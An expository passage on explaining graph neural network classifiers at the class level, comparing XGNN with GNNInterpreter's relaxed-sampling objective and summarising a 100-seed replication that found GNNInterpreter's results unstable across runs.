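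Kamal, Vincent and colleagues raise a related objection in *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*. They consider XGNN's assumption that a single graph can explain a class unrealistic for complex phenomena. Repeating the search with other starting nodes or size limits gives more graphs, but these may not cover the different patterns in a class.

The starting node also stays in the graph permanently, because XGNN has no action that removes nodes and undoing a step affects only the latest edge. A random starting graph can contain just as many irrelevant details, but gradient ascent can remove those that lower the score.

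Yuan and colleagues started the main molecular experiment from a carbon atom because organic compounds generally contain carbon. They then repeated the search for mutagenic graphs with a limit of five atoms, starting once from each of the seven kinds of atom. All seven graphs scored at least 0.9999, and carbon rings and nitro groups appeared again in some of the graphs that started from carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, iodine or fluorine.

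They were more puzzled that the generator could also produce mutagenic graphs with chlorine, which had seemed typical of the non-mutagenic class. They suggest that this may reveal a weakness in the classifier, and that more emphasis on chlorine compounds in training might correct it. But a search that starts from chlorine always produces a graph containing chlorine. Its success shows that chlorine doesn't prevent a mutagenic prediction, but chlorine could still make one less likely. A fixed starting node is more informative here than a random graph, because the researcher knows which feature was imposed and can change it while keeping the target class the same.

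### Rules, a second network and one label per node

XGNN improves on an unconstrained search by adding only whole edges and enforcing valence limits. Its graphs are also always connected, because each new atom joins an existing one. But the valence rule covers only a small part of chemistry. It excludes a hydrogen atom with two bonds, yet it would allow a ring of three oxygen atoms, which is not a stable molecule. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs may not represent real compounds.

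Yu and Gao (2024), in *MAGE*, measured how often XGNN's graphs were chemically valid with this rule in place. On the larger Mutagenicity dataset, only 34 percent were valid for one class and 25 percent for the other. On the AIDS dataset, 92 and 71 percent were valid. They attribute many of the failures to impossible rings. XGNN doesn't generate bond types, so Yu and Gao had to fill in a default one, which may have caused some of the failures.

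Writing stricter rules takes expert knowledge, and *GNNInterpreter* points out that in many fields nobody can state the rules precisely enough to program them. For instance, it is hard to say what would make a social network invalid. The molecule-design program that inspired XGNN has another safeguard, a network trained to tell generated molecules from real ones. XGNN lacks this, so beyond the rules, nothing pushes its graphs to resemble the data.

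The generator is itself a black box, and Yuan and colleagues concede in their survey that adding one makes an explanation method less trustworthy. The problem is mainly with motifs the generator fails to produce. Anyone can check a finished graph's probability by running the classifier on it, but if a motif appears in no generated graph, either the classifier doesn't use it or the generator never built it. *PAGE* (2022), which explains classes with pieces of real graphs, gives an example from molecules labeled by whether they contain a benzene ring. XGNN placed six carbon atoms but did not close them into a ring, and this alone doesn't show whether the classifier or the generator was responsible. One can rule out a generator failure by trying every possible graph only when the graphs are very small. Yuan and colleagues report that, of all three-node graphs, the triangle does have the highest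 probability of being classified as cyclic.

XGNN is also limited by its list of candidates, which needs one entry for every possible kind of node. Seven elements need only seven entries, but if each atom also had one of four charges, the list would need 28, and a continuous feature such as a measured distance would need infinitely many. XGNN also cannot choose edge features, so it cannot distinguish a single bond from a double one. *GNNInterpreter* avoids the list by optimizing the features directly, and on MUTAG it took 12 seconds per class, compared with 128 for XGNN.

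## GNNInterpreter: gradient ascent on edge probabilities and node features

*GNNInterpreter*, by Xiaoqi Wang and Han-Wei Shen, returns to gradient ascent to avoid XGNN's hand-written rules and second network. The program stores an adjustable number for every possible edge and a short list of numbers for every node, and it changes them until the classifier responds strongly. It requires access to the classifier's gradients and embeddings and to the training graphs of the target class, which is more than XGNN needs.

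### The objective

Let φ_c(G) be the class score of a graph G, ψ(G) its embedding, and ψ̄_c the average embedding of the training graphs in class c. The method looks for the graph that maximizes

L(G) = φ_c(G) + μ cos(ψ(G), ψ̄_c).

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The constant μ sets how much this similarity counts.

The similarity term is meant to keep the graph realistic. The class score alone may peak at a graph unlike anything in the training data, and Wang and Shen argue that such a peak reveals little about how the network treats real inputs. Instead of using rules as XGNN does, they rely on what the network has learned about the data, and assume that a graph with a typical embedding will be fairly typical itself. They set μ to 10 for MUTAG, because molecules must obey chemical rules, and to 1 for their other datasets.

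This safeguard can miss invalid graphs. The network computes the class score from the embedding, so both terms depend only on the embedding, and two graphs with the same embedding always get the same values. The MUTAG classifier averages its node vectors, so two copies of a molecule side by side have the same embedding as one copy. Breaking a chemical rule can change L only if it changes the embedding, and training did not reward the classifier for detecting violations, since the training data contained none.

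The cosine also ignores length. If the average embedding is (3,4), a graph with the embedding (300,400) counts as perfectly similar, even if no training graph has values near that large. The average can also fall between two patterns. If half the graphs in a class have the embedding (1,0) and half have (0,1), the average is (0.5,0.5). Each real graph then has a cosine of 0.71 with the average, while a graph that mixes both patterns and has the embedding (1,1) has a cosine of 1. Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues repeated the experiments in *[Re] GNNInterpreter* and found that setting μ to 0 made almost no difference on MUTAG, so the term may matter less than its purpose suggests.

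### A graph made of coin tosses

Instead of changing edges directly, Wang and Shen adjust the probabilities of a random graph. Each possible edge a_ij is a coin toss that comes up 1 with its own probability θ_ij. Each node's feature x_i, such as its element, is a draw from a list of categories with probabilities p_i, and if the data have edge types, each type z_ij is a similar draw. All these draws are independent, so the probability of a whole graph is a product:

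P(G) = ∏_i P(x_i) × ∏_(i<j) P(a_ij) P(z_ij).

With 20 nodes and seven elements, the program adjusts 190 edge probabilities and 20 lists of seven numbers. Wang and Shen call this a Gilbert random graph, though in Gilbert's model all edges share one probability. They rejected the Erdős–Rényi model because it fixes the number of edges in advance, and they wanted the search to find that number.

GNNInterpreter maximizes the average of L over the random graphs. Unlike L itself, this average changes smoothly with the edge probabilities. If adding an edge raises L from 2 to 5, and the edge is present with probability θ, the average is 2 + 3θ, which has a slope of 3.

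Computing the average exactly would mean running the classifier on 2¹⁹⁰ graphs, so the program has to estimate it from samples. But an individual coin toss has no useful gradient, because if θ rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the same random draw nearly always gives the same outcome. XGNN avoids this problem by using reinforcement learning, whose gradient estimates can be very noisy. GNNInterpreter instead uses a relaxation of the coin toss.

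### The Concrete distribution

To sample an edge with probability θ, a computer converts θ to ω = log(θ/(1 − θ)), draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and adds the noise log u − log(1 − u) to ω. The edge is present if the sum is positive. This happens exactly when u is greater than 1 − θ, which has probability θ.

Only the final comparison with zero is abrupt. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, replaced it with a sigmoid, and GNNInterpreter samples its edges the same way:

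ã_ij = sigmoid((ω_ij + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ).

All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on ω, so the gradient can pass from the sampled edge ã back to ω. The constant τ is called the temperature.

For an edge with θ = 0.6, ω is 0.405. If the computer draws u = 0.3, the noise is log 0.3 − log 0.7 = −0.847, and adding it to ω gives −0.442. Dividing by a temperature of 0.2 gives −2.21, and the sigmoid of that is 0.10, so the relaxed sample includes the edge with a weight of 0.10. An ordinary coin toss with the same u would have left the edge out, since 0.3 is less than 1 − 0.6. The table repeats the calculation for other temperatures and for a second draw.

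| Temperature τ | Edge at u = 0.3 | Edge at u = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.998 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 1.000 |

Lower temperatures push the samples toward 0 and 1. At any temperature, a sample exceeds 0.5 with probability exactly θ, so rounding it is equivalent to the original coin toss.

Very low temperatures instead make the gradient estimate noisy, because most samples then contribute almost no gradient and a few contribute a great deal. The slope of the sample with respect to ω is ã(1 − ã)/τ. At τ = 0.2 it is 0.45 for the sample of 0.10 but only 0.009 for the sample of 0.998.

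High temperatures let the optimization exploit values between 0 and 1. Maddison and colleagues prove that at temperatures up to 1, the distribution of a yes-or-no variable has no peak between 0 and 1. Above 1, the variable can settle at a value such as 0.5, and performance drops when the program switches to values of exactly 0 or 1. In their experiments, which trained networks with discrete internal units, 2/3 was the best single setting. Wang and Shen use 0.2 throughout, but an edge with θ = 0.5 still lands between 0.1 and 0.9 in 22 percent of draws.

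Node features are sampled similarly, with softmax in place of the sigmoid and a separate noise term −log(−log u) for each category. Suppose a node has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and the computer draws 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 for u. At τ = 0.2, the sampled atom is 98.9 percent nitrogen and 1.1 percent carbon, with a trace of oxygen. Continuous features, such as a measured distance, need no relaxation because they already have a gradient.

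### The algorithm

For one target class, the program runs as follows.

1. Compute the average embedding ψ̄_c from the training graphs and give all the adjustable numbers starting values.
2. Draw K relaxed graphs with the sampling formulas. Wang and Shen use K = 10.
3. Run the classifier on each of them to get its class score and embedding.
4. Average L over the K graphs and subtract the penalties described below.
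5. Compute the gradient with respect to the adjustable numbers and take a step uphill.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the values settle.
7. Convert the numbers to probabilities and draw a graph with whole edges and definite node features.

In the four-node example, a search that started with equal weights never moved. The random draws in step 2 also help avoid this problem. GNNInterpreter could start with every θ at 0.5 and still make progress, because each of its ten sampled graphs is asymmetric in a different way. Chance then determines which edges become more likely than others early in the search.

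Vasilcoiu and colleagues found that the public code changes the weight of the budget penalty during a run. The GNNInterpreter paper mentions only a gradual increase of the penalty over the first 500 iterations. In the latest version of the code, the weight shrinks by 5 percent per iteration while the class probability is below 0.9, which lets the graph grow. After that, the weight rises by 10 percent per iteration to make the graph smaller. The run ends early when the graph meets the probability threshold and has no more nodes than a limit set by hand.

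### Weighting messages by edge strength

An ordinary GNN passes messages only along existing edges. GNNInterpreter passes a message between every pair of nodes and multiplies it by the strength of the edge, so an edge with strength 0.1 transmits a tenth of the message. The paper's text defines this strength as the probability θ_ij, but its algorithm listing gives the network the sampled ã_ij.

These two versions give different results. In the four-node example, setting all six edge weights to 0.5 gives a score of 9, while the whole-edge graphs those weights represent average 12. Relaxed samples at τ = 0.2 average 11.4, much closer to 12.

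Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) explain the gap in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* A network's output on the average graph equals its average output over the graphs only if the network is linear in the adjacency matrix. Even a GNN without nonlinear functions stops being linear in that matrix once it has two layers, because the matrix is then multiplied by itself. They studied networks that select the important part of a graph before classifying it, and compared a standard design, which feeds fractional edges to its classifier, with averages over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. The standard design's predictions were two to three times less sensitive to changes in the selected part. This is a good reason to prefer giving the network sampled edges, and drawing ten sets of edges would be pointless if the network received only the probabilities.

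When messages are multiplied by edge strength, an edge of strength 0 is not always equivalent to no edge. A message multiplied by 0 has no effect in a layer that adds up its messages, but it can change the result in a layer that averages them, because it still counts toward the number of messages. Suppose a node in a graph of 20 has two real neighbors that each send the number 1. Their average is 1, but if the program also counts the 17 nodes connected by edges of strength 0, the average falls to 0.11. The program therefore has to weight the count by edge strength as well. *GNNInterpreter* describes multiplying the messages as a small modification that suits all message-passing networks, which is true only with adjustments of this kind. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) also distinguishes deleting an edge from suppressing its message, and warns that suppression can produce internal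 computations that never occurred in training.

### The penalties

Two penalties apply to the size of the numbers ω_ij, which together form a table Ω:

R_L1 = ‖Ω‖₁ and R_L2 = ‖Ω‖₂,

the sum of their absolute values and the square root of the sum of their squares. They keep ω out of the range where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so that an edge the search has almost settled can still change. Penalties like these usually make a model sparse by pushing unneeded values to 0, and Wang and Shen mention this advantage too. But ω = 0 means a probability of 0.5, so the penalties turn an irrelevant edge into a fair coin toss instead of removing it. With 20 nodes and no other influence, they would lead to a graph with about 95 edges.

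Removing edges is the job of the budget penalty,

R_b = softplus(Σθ_ij − B)²,

where Σθ_ij is the expected number of edges, B is the budget and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). The softplus function is close to 0 for negative x and close to x for positive x, with a smooth bend in between. For a budget of 20 edges, the penalty is about 0.00005 at 15 expected edges, 0.5 at 20 and 25 at 25. It limits only the expected number, so the final graph can exceed the budget by chance.

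The fourth penalty encourages the graph to hold together:

R_c = Σ_i Σ_(j,k) D_KL(P_ij ‖ P_ik).

The connectivity penalty compares the probabilities of every two edges that share a node i. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is 0 if the probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. It is 0.04 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but 1.76 for 0.9 and 0.1. If a node has one likely edge, the penalty therefore raises the probability of its other edges, and the graph tends to grow outward from there. However, this encourages a connected graph only indirectly. If every other node counts as a possible neighbor, the penalty disappears only when all edges are equally likely. An atom in a molecule has two or three likely bonds and many unlikely ones, so a realistic molecule always incurs some penalty. Unlike XGNN, which produces connected graphs by construction, GNNInterpreter cannot guarantee that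 its graphs are connected.

Wang and Shen chose the penalty weights by grid search, separately for each class. The budget weight ranges from 1 to 10,000 and the connectivity weight from 0 to 100. These settings partly replace XGNN's rules. Users don't have to write down what makes a graph valid, but they still have to judge how large and how well connected it should be, and Vasilcoiu and colleagues argue that this also requires knowledge of the data.

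### Fractional edges in a network trained on whole ones

During the search, GNNInterpreter runs the classifier on graphs with weighted edges, which it never saw in training. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) raises this objection to methods that explain single predictions with weighted edges, arguing that a network trained only on edges of 0 or 1 may give unreliable output on weighted ones. The paper proposes training a second GNN on weighted graphs and explaining that one. The benefit for a model-level method would be doubtful, since the explanation graph might show what the second network had learned rather than the original.

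The low temperature reduces the problem but does not remove it. If all 190 edges have a probability of 0.5, about 41 of them fall between 0.1 and 0.9 in each sample. For an edge with a probability of 0.99, this happens in less than 1 percent of draws, so fractional edges become rare once the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. By then, however, the early samples may have steered the search toward one pattern rather than another.

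Fractional edges can lead the search to a poor graph, but they cannot make that graph's measured class score wrong, because the final graph has only whole edges.

Relaxation also does not always produce the smooth slope it is meant to. On small graphs, Vasilcoiu and colleagues found that removing a single edge could drop the class probability from 1 to 0, and they attribute much of the method's instability to these jumps. If a class depends on whether the graph contains a cycle, one edge can determine the class, and a sample at τ = 0.2 usually falls on one side of the jump or the other.

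### Independent edges and alternative patterns

Independent edge probabilities cannot express "either this pattern or that one". The star and the triangle both have three edges, and both get the four-node network's highest score. A distribution meant to produce the star around node 1 half the time and the triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3 the other half would include edges 1–2 and 1–3 with probability 1, since both shapes contain them. Edge 1–4 belongs only to the star and edge 2–3 only to the triangle, so each would have probability 0.5. Because these two edges are drawn independently, a quarter of the draws contain both, which makes a triangle with an extra node attached, and another quarter contain neither, so only half the draws are a star or a triangle.

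Maximizing the average of L also does not favor keeping several alternatives. With all other probabilities fixed, the average changes linearly with the remaining one, like 2 + 3θ above, so no value in between beats the better of 0 and 1. Moving each edge probability to its better endpoint in turn, and treating the node features likewise, gives a single graph that does at least as well as any mixture. Penalties and fractional samples complicate this, but the learned distribution is best understood as a way to find one graph, not as a description of the variety within a class. If a classifier recognized mutagens by nitro groups or by fused rings, one run might show only nitro groups, or a blend of the two.

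Chanpuriya, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Edge Independent Graph Models*, prove a general limit of this kind. They define the overlap of a distribution as the expected number of edges that two independent draws share, divided by the expected number of edges in one draw. It is 1 if the distribution always produces the same graph. For independent edges,

expected triangles ≤ (√2/3) × (overlap × expected edges)^(3/2).

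With 20 expected edges, the limit is 42 triangles at an overlap of 1 but only 5 at an overlap of 0.25. A distribution with independent edges therefore cannot produce graphs that are both varied and rich in triangles. Similar limits hold for longer cycles. *On the Role of Edge Dependency in Graph Generative Models* (2023) shows that models with more dependence between edges can have more triangles at a lower overlap. XGNN's generator has this dependence because it chooses each edge based on the graph built so far. These theorems matter most for programs that imitate whole families of networks and less for a method that needs only one good graph.

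Even a single pattern can be hard to reproduce when each edge is sampled independently. Suppose the search has found a pattern of 20 edges on 20 nodes, with a probability of 0.95 for each edge in the pattern and 0.02 for each of the other 170. A sampled graph has a 36 percent chance of containing all 20 edges and a 3 percent chance of containing none of the others, so only about one sample in 90 matches the pattern exactly. A researcher would have to sample many graphs and compare their scores, or round the probabilities.

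Wang and Shen acknowledge that the independence assumption may not hold, but argue that the search still accounts for dependence between edges. The gradient passes back through the network's message passing, which combines information from the whole graph, so the update to each edge depends on the others. They are right about the updates. In the four-node example, the gradient for an edge is 2(d_i + d_j), so edges that share nodes reinforce one another, and three separate probabilities can converge on a triangle. But this coordination only helps the search settle on a pattern. Once the probabilities are final, the program samples each edge independently, as Wang and Shen say, and no setting of the probabilities can make one edge appear only when another is absent.

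For classes with several patterns, Wang and Shen suggest running the method repeatedly from different random starting values. This can produce both the star and the triangle, but the researcher can't tell how many runs are enough.

### Running time compared with XGNN

Repeated runs are practical only if each is fast. Wang and Shen estimate how long a run takes by counting operations. Sampling a relaxed graph with N nodes and running the classifier on it both take time proportional to N², because every pair of nodes exchanges a message. A run with T iterations and K samples per iteration therefore takes time proportional to TKN².

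In XGNN, a rollout can take up to M steps, where M is the number of edges in the finished graph. Each step runs the classifier, which takes time proportional to M, so a full-length rollout takes time proportional to M². The program performs R rollouts after each of the M edges it adds, so the time grows as RM³ for one graph and TRM³ for T graphs during training. A connected graph with N nodes has at least N − 1 edges, so M³ grows faster than N². With 20 nodes, 20 edges and ten samples or rollouts, the formulas give 4,000 units of work for one GNNInterpreter iteration and 80,000 for one XGNN training graph.

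The comparison treats T as equal for both methods, but T counts iterations of gradient ascent for GNNInterpreter and training graphs for XGNN's generator, and there is no argument that the two methods need similar numbers. Measured times are more convincing. In the original tests, GNNInterpreter was ten times as fast as XGNN on MUTAG but only about twice as fast on Is_Acyclic, where it took 20 seconds per class against 45. On their own computer, Vasilcoiu and colleagues measured 0.79 seconds for GNNInterpreter on MUTAG and 38.83 for XGNN, a factor of 49.

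They also point out that getting one good result usually takes longer than a single run, because on most datasets they had to try several seeds, sometimes as many as 20. Twenty runs on MUTAG would still take only 16 seconds, less than half the time of one XGNN run. On the Motif dataset, where a graph's class depends on the small pattern attached to it, a run took 19 seconds, so 20 runs would take more than six minutes, not counting the time spent tuning the penalties. Wang and Shen could not get acceptable explanation graphs from XGNN on that dataset, so there is no XGNN time for comparison.

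## Do GNNInterpreter's graphs show the learned rules? The original tests and a repetition with 100 seeds

GNNInterpreter's speed is useful only if its graphs show what the classifier learned. To check this, Wang and Shen mostly used artificial graphs labeled by known rules, so anyone can compare an explanation graph with the rule behind the labels. A mismatch can mean that the search failed. It can also mean that the classifier learned a different rule that happens to give the right labels, which is what the method is supposed to reveal. Much of the disagreement about GNNInterpreter arises because these two cases are hard to tell apart.

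### The artificial datasets

Three of the four datasets build on the Rome graphs, a public collection of 11,534 graphs with 10 to 100 nodes. To make a Motif graph, a program randomly colors the nodes of a Rome graph with five colors and joins it by one edge to a small motif. The House motif is a square with a triangular roof, and House-X adds both diagonals of the square. Complete-4 and Complete-5 have four and five nodes, with an edge between every pair. Graphs in a fifth class, Others, get one of these motifs with a random edge missing, so the classifier has to detect one missing edge in graphs that average 77 edges.

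In Cyclicity, the edges are red or green. The program removes edges until the graph has at most one cycle, gives that cycle a single color, and then randomly recolors one edge of the cycle, which leaves the edge's color unchanged half the time. If the cycle is still all red or all green, the graph is labeled Red Cyclic or Green Cyclic. All other graphs are labeled Acyclic, including those whose cycle has one edge of the other color.

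ColorConsistency has colored nodes and edges. In a Consistent graph, each edge's color is a mixture of its two nodes' colors, such as yellow between red and green. In an Inconsistent graph, some edges have the wrong color. Shape contains 8,000 lollipops (a fully connected group with a tail), wheels, grids, stars and random graphs, with up to 20 percent extra edges as noise. It does not use the Rome graphs. The classifiers correctly labeled between 97 and 99.6 percent of the test graphs in these datasets.

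### High probabilities and random graphs

For each class, Wang and Shen sampled 1,000 explanation graphs and averaged the probability that the network assigned to that class. For comparison, they did the same with 1,000 random graphs of the dataset's average size. These were Gabriel graphs, which are made by scattering points in a plane and joining any two points if the circle whose diameter is the line between them contains no other point.

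| Dataset | Class | GNNInterpreter | Random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| | Non-mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| Cyclicity | Red Cyclic | 1.000 | 0.023 |
| | Green Cyclic | 1.000 | 0.015 |
| | Acyclic | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Motif | House | 0.918 | 0.000 |
| | House-X | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| | Complete-4 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Complete-5 | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Shape | Lollipop | 0.742 | 0.214 |
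| | Wheel | 0.989 | 0.000 |
| | Grid | 0.996 | 0.151 |
| | Star | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| ColorConsistency | Consistent | 0.968 | 0.017 |
| | Inconsistent | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Is_Acyclic | Cyclic | 0.999 | 0.143 |
| | Acyclic | 1.000 | 0.857 |

The method's graphs get a high class probability for almost every class, but for some classes random graphs do too. Random graphs score 0.932 for the non-mutagenic class, so a graph with no pattern would usually pass as an explanation. The same applies to the Acyclic class in Cyclicity and to the Inconsistent class. Wang and Shen suggest that "non-mutagenic" is the MUTAG classifier's default output when there isn't enough evidence for the other class. A default class may have no pattern to show. A high probability is much stronger evidence of a learned pattern for House-X or Star, where random graphs score 0.

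*GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) gives two examples of meaningless graphs for the non-mutagenic class. One has nearly every possible edge, and the other is little more than a chain of atoms. Both have a class probability of nearly 100 percent and a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average embedding, so they score high on both terms of GNNInterpreter's objective.

The random graphs also revealed a classifier error that can't be seen in the explanation graphs. On Is_Acyclic, the dataset from the XGNN experiments, Wang and Shen trained a classifier that labeled every test graph correctly. GNNInterpreter's graphs matched the labels too, with cycles in those for the cyclic class and none in those for the acyclic class. But the classifier gave Gabriel graphs with 28 nodes, which almost certainly contain cycles, an average probability of 0.857 of being acyclic, so it cannot be detecting cycles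 in general.

When Wang and Shen ran XGNN on the same classifier, its graphs for the cyclic class had an average probability of only 0.076, whereas Yuan and colleagues had reported consistently high probabilities in their own test. The probability was low because the search failed. Despite long tuning, XGNN never produced a graph with more than two nodes, which is too few to form a cycle. Its result for the acyclic class was 0.927, as one would expect if it had built nearly the same tiny graph for both classes. The two papers also tested different classifiers, because the public code lacked the definition needed to load the original and Wang and Shen had to train their own. Theirs pools the node vectors by taking the maximum instead of the average. XGNN can evidently fail on a new classifier, but the 0.076 is little evidence about its graphs when the search succeeds.

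### Explanation graphs that differ from the data

For House and Complete-5, the published explanation graphs match the motif exactly. The Red Cyclic graph contains several red cycles, although no training graph had more than one. Wang and Shen infer that repeated evidence makes the classifier more confident.

The graph for Consistent contains edges of the wrong color, so it belongs to the other class and the classifier is wrong about it. Wang and Shen suspect that the classifier overlooks inconsistency when only a few edges are wrong, but they did not test this further. Their explanation is plausible because the program that made the dataset can recolor anything from a few edges to nearly all of them, so graphs with only one or two wrong edges may have been rare in training.

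For Wheel, GNNInterpreter produced triangles that share a corner, and for Grid, polygons that share edges. *GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts these two graphs against the method because they do not look like real wheels and grids. Wang and Shen blame the classifier, which they think would accept any graph with several triangles around a common node as a wheel. Settling this disagreement would require building such graphs and checking how the classifier labels them. Wang and Shen ran this kind of test only for House-X, Complete-4 and the mutagenic class.

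### The House-X test

The explanation graph for House-X had a class probability of 1 but was not House-X. Wang and Shen compared it with the true motif and inferred a shared rule: the orange and red nodes each have three neighbors, none of them purple, and the green and blue nodes each have four neighbors of different colors. The true motif, with purple at the tip of the roof, is the only graph with one node of each color that satisfies this rule. Other motifs can satisfy it if they contain several nodes of the same color.

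Wang and Shen found eight such false motifs. They attached each motif in turn to the same node of each of 5,000 base graphs and ran the classifier on the resulting graphs. A classifier that recognized House-X exactly would put all the graphs with false motifs in the class Others. The table also includes a similar test for Complete-4.

| Class tested | True motif: graphs assigned to the class, out of 5,000 | Each false motif: graphs assigned to the class, out of 5,000 |
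|---|---|---|
| House-X | 4,990 | 2,749; 2,817; 3,030; 3,192; 3,304; 3,318; 3,566; 4,403 |
| Complete-4 | 5,000 | 2; 2,969; 2,983; 2,986; 3,011; 3,014; 3,033 |

The classifier assigned 66 percent of the graphs with false House-X motifs to House-X and the rest to Others. For every false motif, it assigned more than half of the graphs to House-X. Its accuracy on the ordinary test data did not reveal this weakness, because it had made almost no errors on House-X there.

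The rule is incomplete, though. If the classifier checked nothing else, the false motifs would do as well as the true one, but the weakest does 45 percentage points worse. The test also includes no false motifs that break the rule. The Others class partly makes up for this, because some of its graphs contain a House-X with one edge missing, and removing any edge breaks the rule. The classifier's accuracy is high, so it must reject nearly all of these graphs.

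Some of the confusion may also be unavoidable. Suppose every node in a false motif has neighbors of the same colors as its counterpart in House-X. Then message passing gives both nodes identical vectors after any number of layers, as it does for all the nodes in a ring. Whatever its weights, the classifier could separate the motifs only through the edge to the base graph and the motif's share of the average. If the eight false motifs are of this kind, the test result reflects a limit of message passing as much as a rule the classifier learned from its data.

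### Complete-4: a prediction that failed

For Complete-4, the rule was that every node has three neighbors of different colors. The classifier mistook six of the seven false motifs for Complete-4 in about 60 percent of the graphs, but the seventh in only 2 of 5,000. Wang and Shen conclude that their analysis is correct and do not discuss this exception. The seventh motif also obeys the rule, so the rule must lack some condition that the other six happen to meet.

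The results for those six sets also differ by at most 64 graphs. All six use the same 5,000 base graphs, so the base graph may largely determine whether the classifier makes the mistake. Comparing the base graphs that led to each answer could show what else the classifier relies on.

### Counting nitro groups

On MUTAG, the explanation graph for the mutagenic class contained five nitro groups, and the one for the non-mutagenic class contained no oxygen. Wang and Shen tested whether the classifier responds to the number of nitro groups by making 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 10 nodes and attaching five groups of three nodes to each. They varied how many of the five were nitro groups and filled the others at random.

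| Nitro groups | Classified as mutagenic, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 35 |
| 2 | 83 |
| 3 | 242 |
| 4 | 604 |
| 5 | 929 |

The classifier is more likely to predict "mutagenic" when a graph has more nitro groups, and it almost always predicts "non-mutagenic" when there are none. But the number of nitro groups cannot be the whole rule. The classifier labels most of these random graphs mutagenic only once they have four nitro groups. Four groups have 12 atoms, and the average MUTAG molecule has only 18, so few real molecules can contain that many. Yet two thirds of the molecules in MUTAG are mutagenic, and the classifier labels about 95 percent of the test molecules correctly. Something else in real molecules, perhaps the carbon rings, must contribute to the prediction, and random graphs are unlikely to contain it.

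The test also does not distinguish nitro groups from nitrogen and oxygen atoms in general. That would take a second set of graphs with the same atoms in a different arrangement.

### Why these tests say more than a class probability

GNNInterpreter searches for graphs with a high class score, so a high class probability mainly shows that the search worked. Wang and Shen argue that a probability close to 1 means the graph contains the features the classifier detects. Something in the graph must cause the prediction, but the probability does not show whether it is the nitro groups, the oxygen atoms or the overall shape.

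The false-motif tests instead use one interpretation to predict how the classifier will label graphs that the search never produced. These predictions can be wrong, as one was in the Complete-4 test. The test graphs also resemble the training data apart from the motif, so the results apply to graphs similar to those the classifier normally receives.

Yue and colleagues did the opposite test, removing the motifs from graphs given to a classifier trained on Motif. The classifier labeled at least 99 percent of each motif class correctly when the motifs were present, but assigned at most 0.17 percent of the graphs to their former class after the motifs were removed. It therefore needs something that the motif supplies, though Wang and Shen's tests show that a false motif can often supply it too.

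Lu and colleagues raise another objection to class probability as a measure. A classifier gives lower probabilities to graphs whose patterns it has learned only partly, so a search for the highest probability will tend to miss those patterns, even if they matter for many real graphs.

### The repetition with 100 seeds

According to Vasilcoiu and colleagues, each of the original averages was based on 1,000 graphs from a single search, so the averages cannot show how much results vary between searches. They ran 100 searches per class, each with a different seed, and drew 1,000 graphs from each search. They counted a search as good if the average class probability of its graphs was at least 0.9, and as bad if the average was below 0.1 or the graphs were empty.

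Vasilcoiu and colleagues first had to find workable penalty weights. The weights in the GNNInterpreter paper produced empty graphs on Motif and probabilities of 0 for all four classes they tested on Shape. The example notebooks in the public code use very different weights (for Complete-4, the budget penalty has a weight of 1 instead of 10,000), which worked better but still unevenly, so they tuned the weights themselves. The public classifiers were about as accurate as the paper reports, except on MUTAG, where accuracy was 83 percent instead of 95.

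| Class | Average class probability | Good runs | Bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 0.999 | 100% | 0% |
| Non-mutagenic | 0.943 | 87% | 0% |
| Red Cyclic | 0.926 | 84% | 2% |
| Green Cyclic | 0.665 | 22% | 0% |
| Acyclic | 0.525 | 37% | 40% |
| House | 0.787 | 41% | 8% |
| House-X | 0.276 | 11% | 63% |
| Complete-4 | 0.077 | 6% | 91% |
| Complete-5 | 0.131 | 7% | 82% |
| Lollipop | 0.222 | 0% | 1% |
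| Wheel | 0.840 | 45% | 2% |
| Grid | 0.782 | 2% | 0% |
| Star | 1.000 | 100% | 0% |

For Complete-4, the average fell from 1.000 in the original tests to 0.077 in the repetition. The Lollipop graphs scored barely higher than random graphs, which had scored 0.214. However, the best of the 100 runs averaged above 0.99 for every class except Lollipop and Grid. The original results may therefore come from unusually favorable runs.

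Repeating the search can produce a good graph, but the class probability does not reliably show which graph to keep. If 6 percent of runs are good, 49 runs give a 95 percent chance of at least one good graph, which would take about 16 minutes for Complete-4. One of the searches by Vasilcoiu and colleagues produced exactly House-X, but the classifier gave that graph a probability of only 0.62, so a user who kept only graphs above 0.9 would have discarded it.

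Yue and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared the embeddings of bare motifs with those of whole training graphs, which have more than 50 nodes on average. The motifs' embeddings lay far outside the training graphs' clusters. The similarity term in GNNInterpreter's objective rewards embeddings like those of whole graphs, so it may move the search away from the bare motif. The classifier was also never trained on a motif without a base graph.

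### Two results that did not carry over

Vasilcoiu and colleagues could not repeat the House-X test. Their Motif graphs had class probabilities of 1 but were much larger than the published ones, and they could not find a rule in them, so they had no basis for building false motifs. The newest version of the public code produced graphs four to five times as large as the oldest version did, but even the oldest version's graphs were larger than the published ones. Anyone could still repeat the second half of the original test, since Wang and Shen's paper shows the eight motifs and the trained classifier is public.

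They did repeat the test of the similarity term on the mutagenic class. In the original test, setting the term's weight μ to 0 led to graphs with much higher class scores but no nitro groups. Wang and Shen concluded that the term keeps the graphs meaningful, but they showed only two graphs for each setting. In the repetition, 19 of 20 seeds gave the same graph and class score with μ = 0 as with μ = 10. For the remaining seed, the score was negative without the term and positive with it.

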